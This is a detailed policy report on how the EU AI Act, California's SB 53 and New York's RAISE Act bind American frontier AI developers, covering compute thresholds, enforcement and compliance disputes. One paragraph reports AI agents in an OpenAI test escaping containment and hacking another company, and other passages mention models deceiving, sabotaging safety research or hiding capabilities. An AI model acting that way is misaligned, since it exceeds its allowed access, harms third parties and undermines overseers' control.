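# EU general-purpose AI rules and US state laws as binding duties on American frontier developers

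## The three laws and how they came to cover American developers

Three laws set safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest and also regulates other AI products, from hiring software to medical devices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most frontier developers are American, but the United States has no federal law of this kind.

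### Models, compute and companies

A model is the trained component inside an AI product, such as the GPT models inside ChatGPT. The European rules in this report apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, such a model shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other companies' systems. Legislators in California and New York call nearly the same thing a "foundation model". The company responsible for a model is called its "provider" in the EU rules and its "developer" in the state laws.

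All three laws reserve their heaviest duties for an upper tier, defined mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve its outputs. By a common rule of thumb, it takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a "GPAI model with systemic risk", and well under the 10^26 at which the state laws begin. Compute is practical for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

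The legislators had many of the same dangers in mind. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names cyberattacks, models that slip out of human control, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The states use the term "catastrophic risk", which the text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. Unlike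 the European list, this definition does not include manipulation or damage to fundamental rights.

California's influence comes from the companies based there. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state and credited its universities and workforce. His office repeated the count in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and added that more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine-learning startups in 2024 went to the San Francisco Bay Area. These are a governor's figures about his own state, and they cover AI companies of every kind, not just frontier developers. Still, the venture capital figure helps explain why frontier developers are concentrated there, since a single training run can cost more than most young companies could raise elsewhere.

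The AI Act applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, including American companies, wherever they are based, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. "Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business, and most of the EU duties depend on that event. New York's RAISE Act also requires a local connection, though a looser one. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

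### The European timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages over several years. Bans on certain practices, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, came first, in February 2025. The duties on GPAI providers followed on 2 August 2025. Article 101, which covers fines for those providers, did not apply on that date, according to the current wording of Article 113 in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For a year, companies owed the duties but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine them for a breach.

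During that year, developers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission of these models and assess and reduce their systemic risks. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI providers, collected information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official FAQ answer, describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" that would continue, and perhaps intensify, once the formal powers took effect.

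On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign and follow it can use it to show compliance with the Act, and others must show compliance another way. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as European firms such as Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

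The AI Office gained its enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026. But providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. One company can therefore have some models under the full regime and others still in transition, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to determine which models are in each group and document their reasoning. Because frontier developers replace their leading models quickly, the extra time mostly benefits older products.

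In 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act, but not the rules for GPAI models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems. The deadline for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance. Neither reason applied much to GPAI models, whose providers had the Code for guidance and answer only to the Commission.

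The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office's powers began. Cooley lists both those powers and the GPAI duties among the things the Omnibus left unchanged. The office already had sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and the Omnibus extended its supervision to systems built on a model from elsewhere in the same corporate group, with exceptions for sectors such as banking and policing. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

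### California's two attempts

Before California adopted its current law, its legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made frontier companies determine whether their models could lead to mass death or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). The switch would have covered only models under a company's direct control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to the governor that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

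Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, citing flaws in its design. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He accepted that states could regulate in this area, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the veto left developers facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was a fair description of frontier safety law in America. The EU's AI Act had been in force for eight weeks, but its GPAI duties would not apply for another ten months.

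The governor then asked a group of academics to study the question. Their report appeared in 2025, and Wiener reworked his next bill, SB 53, around its emphasis on transparency. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

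What survived is mainly a disclosure law. A "large frontier developer" is one with a model above the compute line and more than $500 million in annual revenue. It must publish and follow a frontier framework, a written account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state; the EU's nearest counterpart is the "serious incident". The Act also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk and bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own frontier safety rules. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected the Act to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country.

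Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it relied on scale, and SB 53 does too. But SB 53 imposes lighter duties, and it requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These recommendations partly address his worry that a fixed threshold would become outdated. They don't address his other worry, that small models could also be dangerous. The legislature acknowledged that risk in its findings and left it to future legislation.

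The argument over the veto resumed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had broken out of containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A state official told a legislative hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the older bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Neither claim can be proved, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. The point about audits is better supported, because outside investigators examined the OpenAI incident only because the company let them in, and they worked within limits that the company had negotiated.

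### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it through a "chapter amendment", a second bill that New York uses to change a law after signature. The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that has California's compute and revenue thresholds and much of California's wording. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), nonetheless calls some provisions a "marked departure" from SB 53, above all a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

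The amendment also changed who would run the law. The original bill would have let New York's Attorney General demand a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final text, developers report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and the largest developers fund the office through an annual assessment.

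New York's original Act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the amendment, moves the effective date to 1 January 2027. Until then the RAISE Act binds nobody, so accounts that count it among the laws American developers already obey are premature.

### Who enforces what, and since when

| | AI Act, GPAI rules | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
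|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Penalties possible from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports go to | AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Who pursues penalties | European Commission, through the AI Office | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General; the new office for missing or false disclosure statements |

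The AI Act was the first of the three laws to bind American developers, and the only one to do so from August to December 2025, but nobody could fine them for breaking its GPAI rules during those months. California was the first to be able to penalize them, and from January to the end of July 2026 its Attorney General was the only official in the table who could seek a penalty.

There is no federal column because Congress has passed no frontier statute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The Trump administration prefers a single federal law to a patchwork of state laws, and Wiley notes that the RAISE Act is in tension with that aim.

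From January 2027, an American frontier developer will answer to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and New York, but to no equivalent regulator in Washington. A common view is that the rules from Brussels are the ones that actually govern what the company does. People who hold this view often add that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would leave Brussels as the only venue for frontier rules.

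## What makes a rule binding: statutes, codes and self-written promises

Whether Brussels governs what American developers do depends partly on what "binding" means. The word can cover four separate questions:

- Does the company have a legal duty?
- Who decides what the duty requires in detail, a public authority or the company?
- Can anyone punish the company for a breach?
- Did the company act differently because of the rule?

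Legal duties, fines and changes in company practice do not always occur together. In the first year of the EU's GPAI rules, for example, providers had legal duties but faced no fines. A company may also change its practices to keep a voluntary promise, even though it has no legal duty to do so.

Whether a rule changed a company's conduct is the hardest question to answer, because it requires guessing what the company would have done without the rule. OpenAI, for example, published a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities about two years before SB 53 required one, so the existence of its framework in 2026 is weak evidence of the law's influence. Better evidence would be a change that a company made soon after a law took effect and attributed to the law.

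### The AI Act is law, but the Code is not

In the EU, the duties come from the statute. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text, requires GPAI providers to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply if a provider releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). All of these duties apply whether or not a company has signed the Code of Practice, and signing only changes how the company shows that it complies.

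Some duties are specific. For instance, the training summary must follow a template from the AI Office. Article 55 is much more open. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, but an engineer could not work out from those words which tests to run or when a model is too dangerous to release.

The Code fills much of that gap. It has its present status because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was adequate (European Commission, 2025). Signatories write a safety and security framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and submit both through a channel the Commission runs for such documents. So even in the EU, the company writes part of the detail. The difference from California is that the Commission can find these documents inadequate and request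 changes.

### What a provider gains by signing

In its July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models, the European Commission (2025) promised companies that sign and adhere to the Code that it would focus on whether they keep their Code commitments. That inquiry is narrower and more predictable than an open-ended review under Articles 53 and 55. Signatories can also expect more trust, and the Commission may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out.

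A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must use other means to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Article 53 requires a company that has not signed the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains how its approach still satisfies the Act. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing.

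Signing the Code is worth much less if the AI Office sends signatories and non-signatories the same questions. If the office visibly treats them differently, more providers will have a reason to sign, as Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Meta, the best-known company outside the Code, would then face a choice between joining and heavier scrutiny.

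The guidelines are not law either. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But it also says there that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them takes the risk that the Court will agree with the Commission.

### Why a harmonised standard would be stronger

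The Act allows providers to rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Following such a standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", meaning the Commission must assume that the provider complies with every duty the standard covers unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise.

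A signatory to the Code can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission can still find a breach of the Act. In a recital to the July 2026 Omnibus, the European Union describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. In practice, adherence probably protects a company more than its legal status suggests, because the Commission has judged the Code adequate and would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed it faithfully.

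The same Omnibus amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. The stated reason was that formal approval was not strictly necessary for a tool with such modest legal effects. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, but under the recital, providers can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

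The Commission can also set the content of the duties itself. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, retains the Commission's power to impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It also retains the power to adopt "common specifications" when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable. These specifications carry the same presumption as a standard, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the Code credible, since the Commission could replace a failed code with rules that apply to everyone.

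### What happens when a signatory breaks the Code

Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds: infringing the Act, mishandling a request for information, refusing a measure the Commission has requested, and denying access to a model for evaluation. To fine a signatory for skipping a test that the Code calls for, the Commission would have to show that the omission also breached Article 55, or formally request the test and be refused.

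Lying about compliance with the Code is riskier. If a provider drops a measure but claims to still follow it when answering a formal request, the Commission can fine the provider for supplying misleading information, even without any other violation.

The AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented their commitments as acting in good faith rather than as having broken them. That policy ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission began to enforce full compliance.

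There is less evidence about how companies behave. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it, and that the AI Office has held technical dialogues with them "to improve their practices". This statement gives the purpose of the dialogues but does not identify any test that a company added or release that it delayed as a result. The Commission also has an obvious interest in presenting its first year as productive.

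### How a company's offer becomes an EU obligation

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission make some providers' promises legally binding. Before the Commission requests a measure from a provider, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers steps during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

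Suppose the AI Office worries that a model gives too much help with cyberattacks, and the provider offers to restrict the most dangerous functions to vetted customers. The provider largely writes the terms, but they become a legal obligation only if the Commission adopts a decision accepting them. That decision does not bind the provider's competitors. An informal assurance given in one of the AI Office's technical dialogues does not become binding in this way. Neither does a commitment about copyright or paperwork, because the procedure covers only systemic risk.

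Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by offering to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. But Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition enforcement regulation, expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment, while Article 101 of the AI Act mentions Article 93 commitments only as a factor in setting the size of a fine. The Commission could argue that a broken commitment infringes "the relevant provisions" of the Act, or it could formally request the same measure and fine the provider for refusing. Either route would probably work, but the provider would have grounds to contest it.

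### California makes companies keep their own promises

SB 53's central requirement appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*: a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier framework. The statute lists the subjects that the framework has to address, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards that follow. It can revise the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

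Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Now, once a developer has published its framework, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if the developer breaks it or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

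The state does set the content of some other duties. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it, and the reporting section, available from Counsel Stack, specifies what the report form must include, such as whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The same section also has an unusual way of making nonbinding rules binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard, which can be a guidance document, as a substitute for the state's. A developer that opts to follow that standard violates California law if it fails to do so.

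Self-written frameworks have a weakness as binding rules, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A developer that commits to a specific test before every release takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "appropriate" testing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this weakness, since researchers and journalists can compare them and criticise evasive ones. But the statute gives the Attorney General no obvious way to require a stricter threshold than the company chose.

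### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over this part of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The rating meant that OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding to facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

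OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

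OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

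The Midas Project contested both parts of this answer. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy, given that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

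The dispute over wording is the more serious one for OpenAI. If the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, the model's autonomy is irrelevant, and a clarification in a release document would not obviously change what OpenAI had already promised. If the framework always included the condition about autonomy, the case depends on whether OpenAI's tests were good enough, and a court would probably give the company some latitude because nobody can measure autonomy directly. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That exception could protect OpenAI's public claims of compliance, but it does not cover a breach of the framework itself.

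The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of her report, the complaint was still an allegation, with no official finding for or against OpenAI.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Because of SB 53, the dispute in February 2026 concerned a possible violation of state law, whereas a year earlier it would have concerned a voluntary policy that OpenAI was free to disregard. The episode is not evidence that the law changed OpenAI's conduct, since OpenAI released the model and stood by its decision.

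### OpenAI's separate agreement with California

OpenAI also has obligations in California that don't come from any of the three laws. In October 2025 it converted its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had a say in the restructuring because his office supervises charitable assets. He agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made commitments in a memorandum of understanding.

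Some of these concern safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee keeps the authority to halt the release of a model. The committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, but SB 53 gives no outside body a comparable power.

OpenAI negotiated these terms rather than writing them alone, and they bind only OpenAI, not Anthropic or Google. If OpenAI broke them, the Attorney General would have to rely on the agreement and on his powers over charities, not on SB 53's penalties. A federal law that displaced SB 53 would therefore not necessarily release OpenAI from these commitments.

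## Which developers and models each law covers

The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to any developer that meets their definitions, while California's agreement with OpenAI applies only to that company. Compute thresholds decide most cases, but the Commission can also move individual models into or out of the EU's upper tier. Neither state law gives its officials that power.

### The EU's lines at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

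The AI Act's definition of a GPAI model sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model normally counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold, but it is not a GPAI model because it can do little else.

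The upper tier covers GPAI models that carry systemic risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it, which it can do without new legislation.

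A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model exceeding the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing hardware well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25.

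### Moving a model across the EU line

When notifying the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, even though it exceeds the compute threshold. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the upper-tier duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission compares the model with the best models at the time of notification, so this argument should become easier each year for models just over the threshold. A provider can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the upper tier requires.

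The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as upper-tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that tier. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size and its number of users. The Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

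Until the Commission designates such a model, its provider doesn't have to notify anyone or meet the upper-tier duties, however capable the model is. These duties therefore apply only if the Commission notices the model and gathers enough evidence to designate it.

### Modified models and new versions

Many companies fine-tune other developers' models, which means training them further. In the EU, such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other GPAI models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. A company that exceeds the cutoff with a systemic-risk model takes on the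 upper-tier duties itself.

The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one of its own large pre-training runs as a single model, even if the developer trains a version further and sells it under a new name. Pre-training is the initial training on a broad mass of data.

Under the transition period, a version released in 2026 can still have until August 2027 to comply if an earlier version from the same training run was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission accepts this result and adds that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public.

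### The states' test: compute, then revenue

The California and New York laws define a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a research lab with few sales of its own can still qualify if it belongs to a high-revenue corporate group. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the legislature raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

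Both states count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward a model's compute total. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its original training run, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer in California, because SB 53 requires the company itself to have used, or intend to use, that much compute. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them.

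New York's Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. It also requires a connection to the state. California's SB 53 has neither exemption and no express territorial limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that California's law may therefore apply beyond its borders, while Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

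The version of New York's law that Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation", or training one model on another's outputs. A "large developer" was one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The March 2026 amendments removed both cost tests and the distillation clause, and added the revenue test. Without the cost tests, a developer can't leave the law's scope simply because chips become cheaper.

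### Worked examples

The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token makes it possible to place a model under all three laws. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half of the states'. A larger model might have one trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text. "Active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those add to the compute:

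6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

This model crosses both lines. What the states then require depends on how much money its developer makes.

| Model and developer | Training compute | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | GPAI model; upper tier only if the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
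| 1 trillion active parameters, developer earns $2 billion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer |
| Same model, developer earns $100 million | 1.8 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, lighter duties |

The New York entries are for a model with a connection to the state. The developer with $100 million in revenue still has to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a frontier framework. In New York it would also avoid most of the risk of penalties, because the Act reserves civil enforcement of its heavier duties for large frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its revenue would not affect its position in the EU, where the upper tier has no revenue test.

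Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the states' threshold in about a month.

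### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation complicates laws based on compute because a small "student" model can learn much of a large "teacher" model's ability with little compute. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. They count the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training data, including text the developer later discarded, unless that data is publicly accessible.

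Generating text that is later discarded can push a small model over the EU threshold. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with one trillion active parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total stays well below the threshold. If the teacher instead generated ten trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best tenth, generating them would alone take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that the small model carries systemic risk.

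*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller variant of a GPAI model is still a GPAI model. It is less clear whether the variant also inherits systemic-risk status. If one company made both the larger "teacher" model and the smaller "student", the Commission could argue that the student is a later version of the teacher and so legally the same model. But even then, the guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute, which suggests that the student should have its own compute total.

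The rules for student models are simpler and more lenient in California and New York. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP is far below the 10^26 threshold, and New York no longer has a clause that would cover it. If the same company trained the teacher with more than 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer because of the teacher. If a competitor built the student from the teacher's outputs, neither state law covers the student, though the EU could still designate it.

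### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

All three laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards its successes. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, just over the states' threshold. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train separate models that score the attempts.

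None of the laws counts the compute a model uses after release to answer its users. This gap is significant because "reasoning" models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so two models with the same training compute can perform quite differently. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, did not try to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. The Commission could designate a model whose strength comes from long reasoning, but California and New York would have to change their definitions to cover it.

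### Open weights and Chinese developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, so that anyone can download and run the models. Models with systemic risk cannot use the EU's open-source exemption. For other models, the Commission's guidelines interpret the exemption narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. When a developer uploads its weights to a public repository, the developer, rather than the repository's owner, is the provider.

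The state laws have no open-source exemption. SB 53 defines deploying a model to include making it available to others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

None of the three laws exempts Chinese developers. A Chinese developer that offers a GPAI model in the EU must generally appoint a representative there, though open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. It can also become a provider without selling anything in Europe. For example, if a Singaporean company builds a product on the model and sells it in France, the Chinese developer is the provider unless it has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU, in which case the Singaporean company is the provider.

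New York's law applies only if someone develops, deploys or operates the model in the state. In California, a court might have to decide how far SB 53 extends, and the argument for covering a Chinese developer would be stronger if it served customers there. Location may not matter if a developer's models fall below the laws' compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. When Epoch AI listed the largest known models in about mid-2025, four Chinese models were above 10^25 FLOP, but none had an estimate above 10^26.

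### How many models are above each line

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed the models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies". Epoch AI later listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, seven of them American. Another 22 models were too close to that level or too poorly documented to rule out. Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26.

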